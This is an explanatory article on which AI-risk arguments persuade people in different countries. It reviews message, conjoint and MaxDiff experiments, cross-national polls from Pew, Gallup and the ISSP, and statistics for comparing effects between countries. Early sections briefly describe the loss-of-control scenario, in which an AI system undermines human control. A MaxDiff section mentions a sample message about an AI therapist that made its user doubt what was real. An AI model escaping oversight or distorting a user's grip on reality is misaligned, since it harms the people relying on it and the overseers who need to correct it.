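# Which arguments about AI risk persuade people in different countries

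## The four arguments and how their persuasive power is tested

Arguments about AI risk are the reasons people give for thinking that artificial intelligence is dangerous and that somebody, usually a government, should act. Campaign groups, politicians and scientists present these arguments to the public in many countries. Researchers also test which ones change people's minds, typically in online surveys. Most of the published tests used American respondents, so it is still an open question whether an argument that persuades Americans also persuades Britons, Germans, Poles or Indians.

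### The arguments

The loss-of-control argument is the claim that advanced AI may escape human control and cause catastrophe, up to human extinction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, define the scenario strictly. One or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gives it the chance. Experts disagree about how likely this is. A campaigner might put the argument like this: *AI companies are building systems that may soon act in ways nobody can stop. If one of them escaped human control, humanity might not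 survive it.*

The misuse argument is the claim that people will use AI to do harm. Bengio and colleagues list fraud and blackmail, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. A sample message: *Criminals already use AI to copy a relative's voice and ask for money. With stronger systems, a small group could fake an election scandal or build a biological weapon.*

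According to the job-loss argument, AI will remove jobs or make work and pay worse. It needs neither a villain nor a malfunction, since the harm comes from employers using a product that works. Economists disagree about the size of the effect, and some expect new jobs to make up for the old ones. A sample message: *AI can already do much of the work of clerks, translators and junior programmers. Employers will use it to cut jobs and hold down the pay of everyone who stays.*

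The sovereignty argument is that a country is in danger if it depends on AI that foreign firms or states control, or if it falls behind a rival. It is more about who owns AI than what AI does, which may be why the *International AI Safety Report* has no chapter on it. In a country that buys its AI from abroad, the message might be: *Our hospitals, banks and ministries increasingly rely on AI that a handful of foreign companies own. If those companies or their governments switch it off, we have no replacement.* In the United States, where many of those companies are based, the argument is more naturally about a race with China.

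None of these sample messages comes from a real campaign, and real ones are often harder to sort. One example is a message about autonomous weapons run by AI. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. That person cannot know in advance whom or what it will hit, or exactly when and where, which the ICRC describes as a loss of human control. But somebody also chose to send the weapon out to do harm, and that sounds like misuse.

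Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, most AI weapons would not count as loss of control, because a human operator supervises almost all of those now in use and can step in. Misuse can also involve loss of control, since Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody with malicious intent could direct an AI system to undermine human control. A workable rule is to classify a message by where it puts the blame. *Generals can now send out machines that hunt people* blames the people in command, so it is a misuse argument, while *Machines now choose whom to kill, and nobody knows whom they will choose* blames the machines, so it is a loss-of-control argument. Two experiments on "AI weapons" may therefore have tested different arguments.

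### Message experiments

Suppose that researchers want to know whether the job-loss message above persuades anyone. In a message experiment they recruit, say, 2,000 adults, and a computer decides by chance which 1,000 of them read the message. The other 1,000, the control group, read nothing, or a text about something else. Then everybody answers the same question, for example whether the government should limit the use of AI to replace workers. If 58% of the readers say yes and 52% of the control group do, the treatment effect is 58 − 52 = 6 percentage points. A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages. (The same gap is also a rise of about 11.5 per cent, which sounds more impressive, so it is worth checking which unit a headline uses.)

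The design uses random assignment, which means that who reads what is decided by chance. The two groups should therefore be alike on average in age, income, politics and how worried they already were about AI. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference.

With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point difference between 58% and 52% is 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/1000 + 0.52 × 0.48/1000), or about 4.4 points either way. The true effect could therefore be under 2 points or above 10. Researchers can use an experiment of this size to distinguish a strong message from a useless one, but they will have difficulty ranking two decent ones.

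Chance results are even more likely to mislead when researchers can decide afterwards which of many results to report. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. It seems to be rare in surveys about AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI and found one that mentioned preregistration. Many of those papers were descriptive surveys, where preregistration matters less than in experiments.

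*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The experiments tested whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Participants saw news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Message experiments can also compare arguments with each other in this way, and the measured effect of each argument then depends on what the other group read.

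Of the three formats, only the message experiment can show that a text changed people's answers. But the question usually follows within minutes of the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts unless the researchers ask again later. They also test only one wording, and a clumsy paragraph about job loss can fail where a good one would have worked. People also may not act on the answers they give. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warns against inferring political behaviour from attitudes. It cites research in which people were consistently less willing to use autonomous AI applications than to support policies allowing them.

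When people in the control group are asked how worried they are about AI, their answers measure baseline concern, which is easy to confuse with the treatment effect. A country can have high baseline concern even if the message adds almost nothing to it.

### Conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. To test the job-loss message this way, researchers have to express it as a policy feature, such as a rule for AI at work meant to protect people.

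Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents chose the proposal they preferred in each pair, then rated both on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. They compared three pairs each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, so each person rated 18 proposals.

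The usual summary is the marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose. A marginal mean of 50% means that the feature made no difference on average. The marginal mean understates preferences because in some pairs both proposals have the feature, and respondents still have to choose one. Three features with two values each allow eight different proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg never paired a proposal with its exact copy, so both proposals had the same purpose in 3 out of 7 pairs, or about 43%. If people pick the safety proposal 60% of the time when the purposes differ, the marginal mean for safety is 3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × 60%, or about 55.7%.

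The conjoint task is good at revealing trade-offs because people have to give something up. In an ordinary poll, almost anybody will say that they want safe AI, and many will also say that they want innovation. The task also works across countries, since researchers can show people in Germany and India the same table of features in translation. But the weight of each feature depends on what else is in the table. If the proposals had included a cost in taxes, safety might have counted for less. The separate ratings are useful because somebody who dislikes both proposals still has to pick one.

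This conjoint experiment cannot show whether the job-loss argument persuades people. Every respondent read the same short introduction to the benefits and risks of AI at work before the workplace tasks, so there was no group without it for comparison. Lundgren and Tallberg gave the two sides comparable length to avoid influencing respondents' choices, which was sensible for their purpose. The results describe what people want from regulation after reading a balanced introduction.

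### MaxDiff tests

Campaigners choosing among a dozen or more slogans can use a MaxDiff test (short for maximum difference scaling), in which people repeatedly pick the most and the least compelling of a few messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ran one with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and so saw each message a little more than three times on average.

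If the invented job-loss message were on that list, it would appear about 3,500 times across the whole sample. If people chose it as most compelling 1,300 times and as least compelling 600 times, the simplest score would be (1,300 − 600) / 3,500 = 0.2. A message chosen as most compelling as often as least compelling would score zero. This method has advantages over asking people to rate each message from 1 to 7, because raters tend to give everything high marks and some are more generous than others. Having to choose makes people distinguish between the messages.

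A MaxDiff ranking does not show that anyone changed their mind. The test has no control group, and the score reflects only which texts people found more compelling than the others shown with them, not their views on AI. It would rank the 18 messages from best to worst whether all of them were powerful or none had any effect. People may also be poor judges of what persuades them. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to press for AI regulation, conclude that risks to jobs and children "have the highest potential to mobilize people", but their data show only that Americans found those messages more compelling than the others on the list. Testing whether reading one makes anybody sign a petition would require an experiment with a control group.

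Each theme also had only three messages, so its rank depends partly on how well they were written. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the average for its whole theme. Without it, the theme averaged about zero.

### Who answers, and where

All three formats usually draw on online survey panels, pools of people who have signed up with a company to answer questionnaires, generally for a small payment. Researchers often set quotas so that the sample matches the country in age, gender or education. Dreksler and colleagues report figures from AI SHARE, a database of AI opinion research at Purdue University. Of the 112 studies for which the database gives a sampling method, 43% used online samples without quotas or adjustments, 39% used online samples with them, and 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in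 the population has a known chance of selection.

Panels distort levels of opinion more than they distort treatment effects. Dreksler and colleagues cite a finding by the polling organisation Pew that between 4% and 7% of respondents from open sign-up sources give bogus answers that lean positive. If 5% of a sample says yes to everything, the measured level of agreement is too high, but the difference between the treatment and control groups shrinks by only about a twentieth, because those people are spread equally across both. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within the sample, but it can't correct for people missing from the panel. The sample may therefore differ greatly from the country's population, especially where many people lack steady internet access. A pilot survey by Tahaei and colleagues is a strong example. They recruited 50 people in each of six countries, including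 Chile and Israel, through an online platform and required all of them to be fluent in English. They also excluded 12 of the 300 responses because the text looked AI-generated or copied from the internet.

Whole countries are also missing from the evidence. Dreksler and colleagues limited their review mainly to North America and Europe, especially the United States and Britain, to allow a more thorough analysis of the research available there. They ask readers not to apply the findings to other regions, since attitudes differ markedly between cultures. In AI SHARE, a database of survey questions from 2014 to 2023, 31% of questions went to people in the United States only and 10% to people in Britain only. About three quarters went only to people in the Global North, the world's richer countries, and fewer than one in ten only to people in the Global South.

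Part of this skew arises because the database's creators collected questions in English, so they could easily have missed a study in German or Chinese. Germany had one of the most detailed trackers, a survey of 1,000 people a month between 2020 and 2024, while Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker in the United States. The percentages also cover all questions about AI, most of them plain opinion questions, so they are only a rough guide to where researchers have tested arguments. Who does the research probably matters too. Only six of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed had an author from the Global South, although this figure counts authors, not respondents.

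The same imbalance can appear within a single project. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland to learn what worried the public about AI, but they tested messages only on Americans. A campaigner in Poland can use their work to see how worried Poles are, but would have to rely on the American ranking of messages to choose what to say.

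## Why a worried public is not always a persuadable one

Campaigners choosing what to say look at polls from dozens of countries on how people feel about AI. These polls measure baseline concern, but campaigners need to know the treatment effect, which is how much a message changes that concern. The four invented countries below show how the two can combine. In each, researchers have tested a job-loss message and then asked people whether they are worried that AI will take jobs.

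| Country | Worried in the control group | Worried after reading | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high concern, large effect | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| B: high concern, small effect | 75% | 76% | 1 point |
| C: low concern, large effect | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| D: low concern, small effect | 30% | 31% | 1 point |

In A, a campaigner should simply use the message. In B, most people already agree with it, so the campaigner could take the worry for granted and use the space to argue for a particular law. A poll would be most misleading in C, where a campaigner who saw only the 30% would probably drop the message, although it persuades as many people as it does in A. Most readers in C still aren't worried afterwards, though, which matters if there is a vote next month. In D, it makes sense to try a different argument, or at least different wording, before deciding that nobody cares.

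### What Pew and Gallup found

In a Pew survey of 37 countries published on 17 September 2026, people were pessimistic about both jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The American wording of the jobs question appears in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June. Pew asked them, "Thinking about the U.S. over the next 20 years", whether they thought AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference, with "not sure" as a fourth option. Of these adults, 71% said fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024, and 5% said more.

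АПН, a Russian news agency, listed results for other countries in *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). Australia and South Korea had the highest share of people expecting AI to reduce jobs, at 76% each, compared with 61% in Britain and Canada and 60% in France. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to add jobs (27%) than to remove them (26%). In every country, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. South Korea had the highest share expecting a wider gap, at 54%. People in high-income countries were more likely to expect fewer jobs than people in middle-income countries (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026).

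Gallup, an American polling company, published its own 37-country survey five days after Pew's, and its results sounded much more positive. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found that optimism outweighed concern. More adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

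Gallup ran the survey with Microsoft and measured emotional response, awareness, frequency of use, expected impact and trust. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". In general, individuals who used AI more trusted it more and felt better about it, but wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry.

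Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, also told Gault that worry and stress from other causes may affect how people feel about AI, and that the two cannot be separated in the data. Baseline concern therefore may not mean that people are open to arguments about AI risk. If some of the negative feeling in Palestine comes from living through a war, it may be a poor guide to how Palestinians would react to a message about AI.

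### How both surveys can be right

Pew also asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In most countries the concerned outnumbered the excited. There are at least three ways to reconcile this with Gallup's result, which it seems to contradict.

First, people can expect AI to eliminate jobs and still like it, perhaps because it is useful or because the jobs belong to other people. South Korea, the clearest case, tied for first place in expecting job losses, yet it was one of the few countries in Pew's survey where more people were mainly excited about AI (21%) than mainly concerned.

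Pew's middle option also affects which side appears to lead. If 35 of 100 people are mainly concerned, 15 mainly excited and 50 equally both, concern leads by 35 to 15. If another pollster makes the same people choose between positive and negative, and 40 of the 50 in the middle choose positive, the positive side leads by 55 to 45 without anybody changing their mind. Many people do seem to have mixed feelings. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both.

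American polls show how much answer options can affect results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that all used probability samples. When Pew offered a middle option, 37% of Americans chose it and only 9% gave a positive answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll, where about nine in ten people took a side, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm than good. The questions differed in other ways too, so the middle option doesn't explain the whole gap. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, which agrees with the American result in Gallup's international survey.

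Finally, the two sets of 37 countries differ. Pew's included Germany and France, while Diego-Rosell had not yet seen Gallup's results for either. Gallup plans to cover 140 countries, so its count of 34 out of 37 may not represent the world.

### How much of the difference lies between countries

In the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), research institutes ask people in many countries the same questions. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. People rated on a five-point scale how worried they were that "machines, computer programmes, and Artificial Intelligence (AI)" would, "in the next 10 years", "take over many of the jobs done by humans". On average across countries, about 60% were "very" or "somewhat" worried. Finland was near the bottom at 43%, the United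 States was at 68%, and the Philippines was near the top at 82%.

Two other questions were about how comfortable people would be riding in a driverless car and having a robot operate on them. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and less comfortable than average with driverless cars, but close to the average on robot surgery. So even within one country, concern about AI depends on what the AI is doing.

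Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes. The rest is among people in the same country. The share between countries can be small even though Finland and the Philippines, near opposite ends of the list, are 39 points apart. In a sample with equal numbers of Finns and Filipinos, 62.5% would be worried. If each person scores 1 if worried and 0 if not, the variance of the scores is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. Replacing each person's score with their country's average, 0.43 or 0.82, reduces the variance to 0.195², or about 0.038, which is 16% of the total. The other 84% is within the two countries, because there are plenty of worried Finns and some relaxed Filipinos. Most of the 29 countries are much closer together than these two, so the share between countries is smaller across the whole list.

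The published figure is an intraclass correlation, which applies the same idea to a statistical model. Bautista and colleagues used a null multilevel logistic model. "Multilevel" means that each country has its own level of worry, and "null" means that the model includes nothing else about people, such as their age or education. The model works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who are worried. If σ² is the variance of the countries' log-odds, the usual formula is

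intraclass correlation = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

where π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance that a logistic model assumes among individuals. A result of 5% implies that σ² is about 0.17, and 7% implies about 0.25. With an average of 60%, a country one standard deviation below it would have 48–50% of people worried, and a country one standard deviation above would have 69–71%. So the "5 to 7 percent" is compatible with countries that typically sit about ten points from the average. A politician would not call that small, even though a person's nationality is a poor guide to what that person thinks.

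The share also depends on which countries are surveyed and when. Nineteen of the 29 are European, and only India, the Philippines and South Africa are not rich. A more varied list might well give a higher figure. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, and American opinion about jobs moved by several points in that time, so some of the apparent difference between countries may come from when each was surveyed.

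The intraclass correlation in the ISSP survey shows that countries differ little in their starting level of worry. Nobody in the survey read a message, so the result gives no direct support for the idea that a message that persuades Americans would persuade people elsewhere. To test that, researchers would have to randomise a message in each country and estimate the variance in its effect between countries. Either variance can be large while the other is zero. Every country could start at 60%, and the message could add 15 points in one and nothing in another. Or Finland and the Philippines could start at very different levels, and the message could add 5 points in both.

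### Fear depends on the job that AI is given

Surveys that ask about "jobs" in general leave people to imagine which ones. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), Dong, Conway and colleagues instead asked about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. They recruited 500 people in each of 20 countries, matched to the population on age and gender, and preregistered their hypothesis.

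Participants first rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good doctor, judge or other worker should be. Then they rated how far AI, at its full potential, could have the same eight traits. Finally, they said how much they feared seeing AI in each occupation. The hypothesis was that people would fear AI more in jobs where its perceived potential matched the required traits less well. For example, someone might rate the warmth needed by a care worker at 90 out of 100, the warmth needed by a manager at 40, and AI's potential warmth at 30. The gap is 60 points for the care worker and 10 for the manager, so on warmth alone this person should fear an AI manager less than an AI carer.

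As hypothesized, individuals' fears were associated with the mismatch, and differences between countries in the two sets of ratings predicted which occupations raised more fear in each country. Fear within a country therefore depends on how AI is used, and two publics that are equally nervous on average can still disagree about whether AI should work as a judge or a nurse.

Dong and colleagues describe the differences between countries as far larger than individual variation alone would produce. This is compatible with the ISSP's 5 to 7 percent, because differences can be much too large to be chance and still be a small share of the total variation. Suppose that answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 within each country. The average of 500 people then has a standard error of 30/√500, or about 1.3 points. If the countries' averages have a standard deviation of 7 points,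 chance can't explain that spread, yet the countries account for just 7²/(7² + 30²), or about 5%, of the variation.

The study suggests that campaigners could name a specific occupation in messages about job loss, chosen separately for each country. This is only a hypothesis about persuasion, because Dong and colleagues measured existing fears and did not try to change them. They also measured fear of AI doing the job, not fear of unemployment. A patient may dread being treated by an AI doctor without worrying about human doctors losing their jobs.

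### From worry about jobs to the job-loss argument

If people in a country worry most about jobs, a campaign group's sensible first guess is that the job-loss argument will work best there. People who already fear for jobs don't need to be convinced that the problem is real, and they may pay more attention to a message about it.

Surveys differ on which countries are worried about AI taking jobs. Pew's survey points to Australia and South Korea, while the ISSP points to the Philippines. Pew asks what people expect over 20 years and the ISSP asks how worried they are about the next 10, but expectation and worry don't always go together. In Pew's survey, young people were more likely than older people to expect job losses, but older people were more likely to be concerned about AI in daily life. General worry about AI isn't a reliable guide to worry about jobs either. Dong and colleagues cite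 a 2020 study in which only 25% of Southeast Asians were worried about harmful AI, against 47% of North Americans, yet the ISSP found more worry about jobs in the Philippines than in the United States.

Even a clear message may have little effect where concern is already high. When 82% of people are already worried, at most 18% are left to persuade (a ceiling effect). In Finland, 57% are not worried, so more people could be persuaded, but they may be calm for reasons that a paragraph about AI won't change, such as confidence in their welfare system.

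"Best" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the job-loss argument works better in X than in other countries, or better in X than other arguments do. High concern about jobs establishes neither claim. In the United States, 71% of people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Roser also reports a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A campaigner can't tell from those two figures whether a message about jobs or one about extinction would change more minds.

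The inference looks most promising when the campaign wants to change something other than worry. Suppose that 75% of people in country X are worried about jobs but only 40% support a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. A message that connects the tax to that worry might raise support for the tax to 50% while leaving worry at 75%. X would then look like country B in the table if the survey asked only about worry, even though the message had a large effect on support for the tax.

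## What it means for an argument to work equally well in two countries

When researchers report that a message works equally well in two countries, they may mean that it moves opinion in the same direction in both, that it beats the same rival messages in both, or that it changes as many minds in one as in the other. A message can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the tests need very different amounts of data.

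### Same sign, same order, same size

A message's treatment effects in two countries have the same sign if it raises support for, say, an AI law in both, or lowers it in both. Slough and Tyson (2025) call this sign-congruence in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*. Establishing sign-congruence is enough for a campaign group that only wants to know whether translating a leaflet might backfire. But effects of 12 points and half a point have the same sign, even though the smaller one doesn't justify the printing costs.

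The order of the arguments matters to a group that has space for only one. Suppose that in Country E the job-loss argument adds 8 points, the misuse argument 5 and the loss-of-control argument 2, while in Country F they add 4, 3 and 1. The effects are smaller in F, but a campaigner there who copies E's choice still picks the best argument. In Country G the same arguments add 2, 6 and 3, so a campaigner who copies E would pick the weakest argument, even though every effect is positive. Two countries' rankings can also match by luck, because three arguments have only six possible orders and random rankings would match one time in six.

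An argument's effect must be the same size in two countries before a number from one can be used in the other, for example to predict from an American experiment how much support a British campaign will gain. If the effect is the same and not zero, it also has the same sign in both countries, but the same ranking of arguments doesn't guarantee this. Three arguments that add 8, 5 and 2 points of support in one country might change it by −1, −3 and −6 points in another, where it would be best to use none of them.

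### Equal on which scale?

Suppose that a message raises support for an AI law from 50% to 57% in one country and from 80% to 84% in another.

| Measure of the effect | From 50% to 57% | From 80% to 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 7 | 4 |
| Odds ratio | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| Share of non-supporters won over | 14% | 20% |

The odds are the share of people who support the law divided by the share who don't. In the country where support starts at 50%, the odds rise from 50/50 = 1 to 57/43, or about 1.33 times as high. In the country where it starts at 80%, they rise from 80/20 = 4 to 84/16 = 5.25, or about 1.31 times as high. The last row shows the share of non-supporters who were persuaded, which is 7 out of 50 in the first country and 4 out of 20 in the second, assuming that nobody moved the other way. So the message worked better in the divided country if measured in percentage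 points, about equally well in both if measured by odds, and better in the country that already supported the law if measured by the share of non-supporters persuaded.

None of these scales is wrong. Percentage points suit somebody counting votes, while the odds ratio is closer to the idea that a message gives everybody the same push. In this picture, each person leans towards or away from the law, and says yes once the leaning passes some threshold. A small push converts many people where support is 50%, because many are just short of the threshold. The same push converts fewer where support is 80%, because most people are already past the threshold and fewer are just short of it. At 95% support, an odds ratio of 1.33 would add only about one point.

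On a rating scale, an argument has less room to raise agreement in a country where agreement is already high, which is called a ceiling effect. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and asked how far they agreed that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 6.17 in Germany and 5.49 in China. A message against autonomous weapons could therefore raise the average by at most 0.83 in Germany, but by up to 1.51 in China. If it had a larger effect in China, that wouldn't show that Chinese people are easier to persuade.

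The choice of scale does not affect whether a message raises or lowers support. It also does not affect the ranking of messages tested in one country against the same control group, because the message that leaves the most people in support ranks first on every scale. Claims about the size of an effect do depend on the scale, so researchers who make them should name the scale, preferably before they collect data.

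### How big a gap an experiment can detect

Suppose the researchers choose percentage points. The difference between the treatment effects in countries A and B, and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance), are

D = effect in A − effect in B

SE(D) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where the standard error in each country is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀). Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the readers and of the control group who say yes, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of those groups. The squared errors add up because the national samples are separate, so bad luck in one does nothing to cancel bad luck in the other. A comparison between countries is always less precise than the result in either country.

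Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested a job-loss message in the United States, Germany and Italy, with about 1,100 people in the control group and 880 readers of the message in each country. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and the message raised this by 6.7 points across the three countries together. The standard error for one country is therefore about

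√(0.707 × 0.293/880 + 0.64 × 0.36/1100) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

and for the difference between two countries it is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3.0 points.

At the usual 5% threshold, a measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 3.0, or about 5.9 points. If the true gap were exactly that large, the experiment would miss it half of the time. Researchers normally want at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap, which requires a true gap of (1.96 + 0.84) × 3.0, or about 8.4 points. That is more than the whole effect of the message. If the message added 6.7 points in one country and nothing in another, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about 61% of the time. If it added half as much in the second country as in the first, the experiment would find a significant difference about 20% of the time.

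With samples this small, finding no significant difference between countries is not evidence that the effects are equal. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences by country, but they estimate an effect of 10.8 points in Italy and 2.7 in Germany. That gap of 8.1 points has a standard error of about 3.0, which makes it significant even after correcting for the three comparisons between pairs of countries.

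A significant effect in one country and a non-significant effect in another don't show that an argument works better in the first. The effect in the United States was 6.3 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is significant, while the German effect of 2.7 points with a standard error of 2.3 is not. But the difference between them is 3.6 points with a standard error of 3.1, which chance could easily produce, so these results don't show that the message works on Americans but not on Germans. The German effect could even be negative, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 7 points. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, warned against inferring a difference this way in a blog post, *the difference* (2005), after seeing a leading political scientist and a psychologist each compare a significant effect with a non-significant one and then try to explain the difference.

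### How to show that two effects are about equal

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) says that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that an effect is absent, and recommends equivalence testing instead. Nobody can show that two effects are exactly equal, because any sample contains noise. Researchers can show that the difference is too small to matter, if they decide in advance what "too small" means.

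Suppose that a campaign group would use the same message in both countries unless the effects differed by more than 3 points. This margin is Δ. The researchers then run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the effect in A is at least 3 points smaller than in B, and one against the possibility that it is at least 3 points larger:

z_lower = (D + Δ)/SE(D)

z_upper = (D − Δ)/SE(D)

Researchers can call the effects equivalent if z_lower is above 1.645 and z_upper is below −1.645. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval, D ± 1.645 × SE(D), lies between −3 and 3.

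For the United States and Germany, D is 3.6 with a standard error of 3.1, so z_lower is about 2.1 and z_upper is about 0.2. The test rules out that the message works at least 3 points better on Germans, but not that it works at least 3 points better on Americans. The result is inconclusive because the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

A comparison with a standard error of 3.0 could not have passed this test, because even if the measured effects had been identical, the 90% interval would have run from −4.9 to 4.9. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points when the true effects are identical, researchers would need about 9,300 people in the control group and 7,400 readers in each country. A wider margin would require fewer people, but a margin of 6 points would be nearly as large as the effect itself, so very different results could count as equivalent.

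With large enough samples, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, gives the example of an experiment in which carrying heavy boxes lowers people's mood by 0.32 points, but the researchers only care about changes of at least 0.5. With 15 people in each group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 in each group and otherwise identical data, the researchers can conclude that the boxes affect mood, but not enough to matter. With very large samples, researchers could likewise find that an argument's effect differs between two countries, but by too little to matter.

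*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment in which 403 Americans debated a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. It was the same model under both labels, and it always argued against the participant's initial view on either government surveillance or social media. Participants changed their minds substantially under both labels. The label made no significant difference to how much they changed, and equivalence tests largely supported the absence of an effect. Because all the participants were American, the experiment doesn't show that Americans and Chinese people are equally persuadable. A cross-country study could still use the same design, which measured each person's attitude before and after the debate. This removes much of the noise from people's differing starting points, so fewer participants are needed.

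### Translation

Large samples can't fix a comparison between two countries if the experiments differed without anyone noticing. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, distinguish four things that may change when researchers apply a finding elsewhere: the population, the treatment, the outcome and the context. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) adds, drawing on earlier work by Slough and Tyson, that the control conditions must match. If the German control group reads nothing and the Polish one reads a cheerful article about AI, even a perfectly translated message will seem to have a larger effect in Poland.

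Translation can change both the message and the question that follows it. Jungherr and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in German. The polling company Ipsos translated it into English, and from English into the other languages. Linguists who had not worked on the translation then reviewed it, but some differences remained. In German, the question is whether AI *will* destroy many jobs and lead to high unemployment. In English, it is whether AI *is likely to* cause widespread job displacement and unemployment, and "likely" makes it easier to agree.

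| Risk from AI | German wording | English wording | German average | British average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | "will" | "is likely to" | 4.49 | 5.36 | 0.87 |
| Threat to humanity's existence | "will" | "could" | 5.03 | 5.60 | 0.57 |
| Losing control over our lives | "we risk" | "we risk" | 5.05 | 5.34 | 0.29 |
| Manipulation of voters | "will" | "will" | 5.11 | 5.28 | 0.17 |

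Britons seem more worried than Germans on every row, but the gap is largest on the two rows where the German wording is stronger. The American averages show the same pattern. This doesn't prove that the translation caused the larger gaps, because Germans may really be calmer about jobs. But I would not conclude from the first row that Germans are optimistic.

In a message experiment, a strongly worded question lowers agreement both among people who read the message and in the control group, so most of the distortion disappears when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. A change in the message doesn't cancel out this way, because the control group never sees it. Even a faithful translation can be a different treatment. The American version of the job-loss message warns that the benefits of AI will go to "tech tycoons". For American readers these are mostly fellow Americans,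 but Italian readers may think of foreigners, which brings the message closer to the sovereignty argument.

### Measurement invariance

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in each language or country. Statisticians usually picture an answer on a rating scale as

answer = a + b × attitude + noise

where b is how strongly the answer responds to the person's real attitude, and a is how high people in that country answer for other reasons, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer asks. If b is the same in both countries, the question has metric invariance. If a is also the same, it has scalar invariance.

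To compare baseline concern, researchers need both a and b to be the same in the two countries. To compare treatment effects, they need only b to be the same, because a is in the averages of both the readers and the control group and cancels when they subtract one from the other. Comparing how much a message changes concern in two countries therefore requires one less assumption about a and b than comparing how worried people are, as long as neither country's answers are near the top of the scale.

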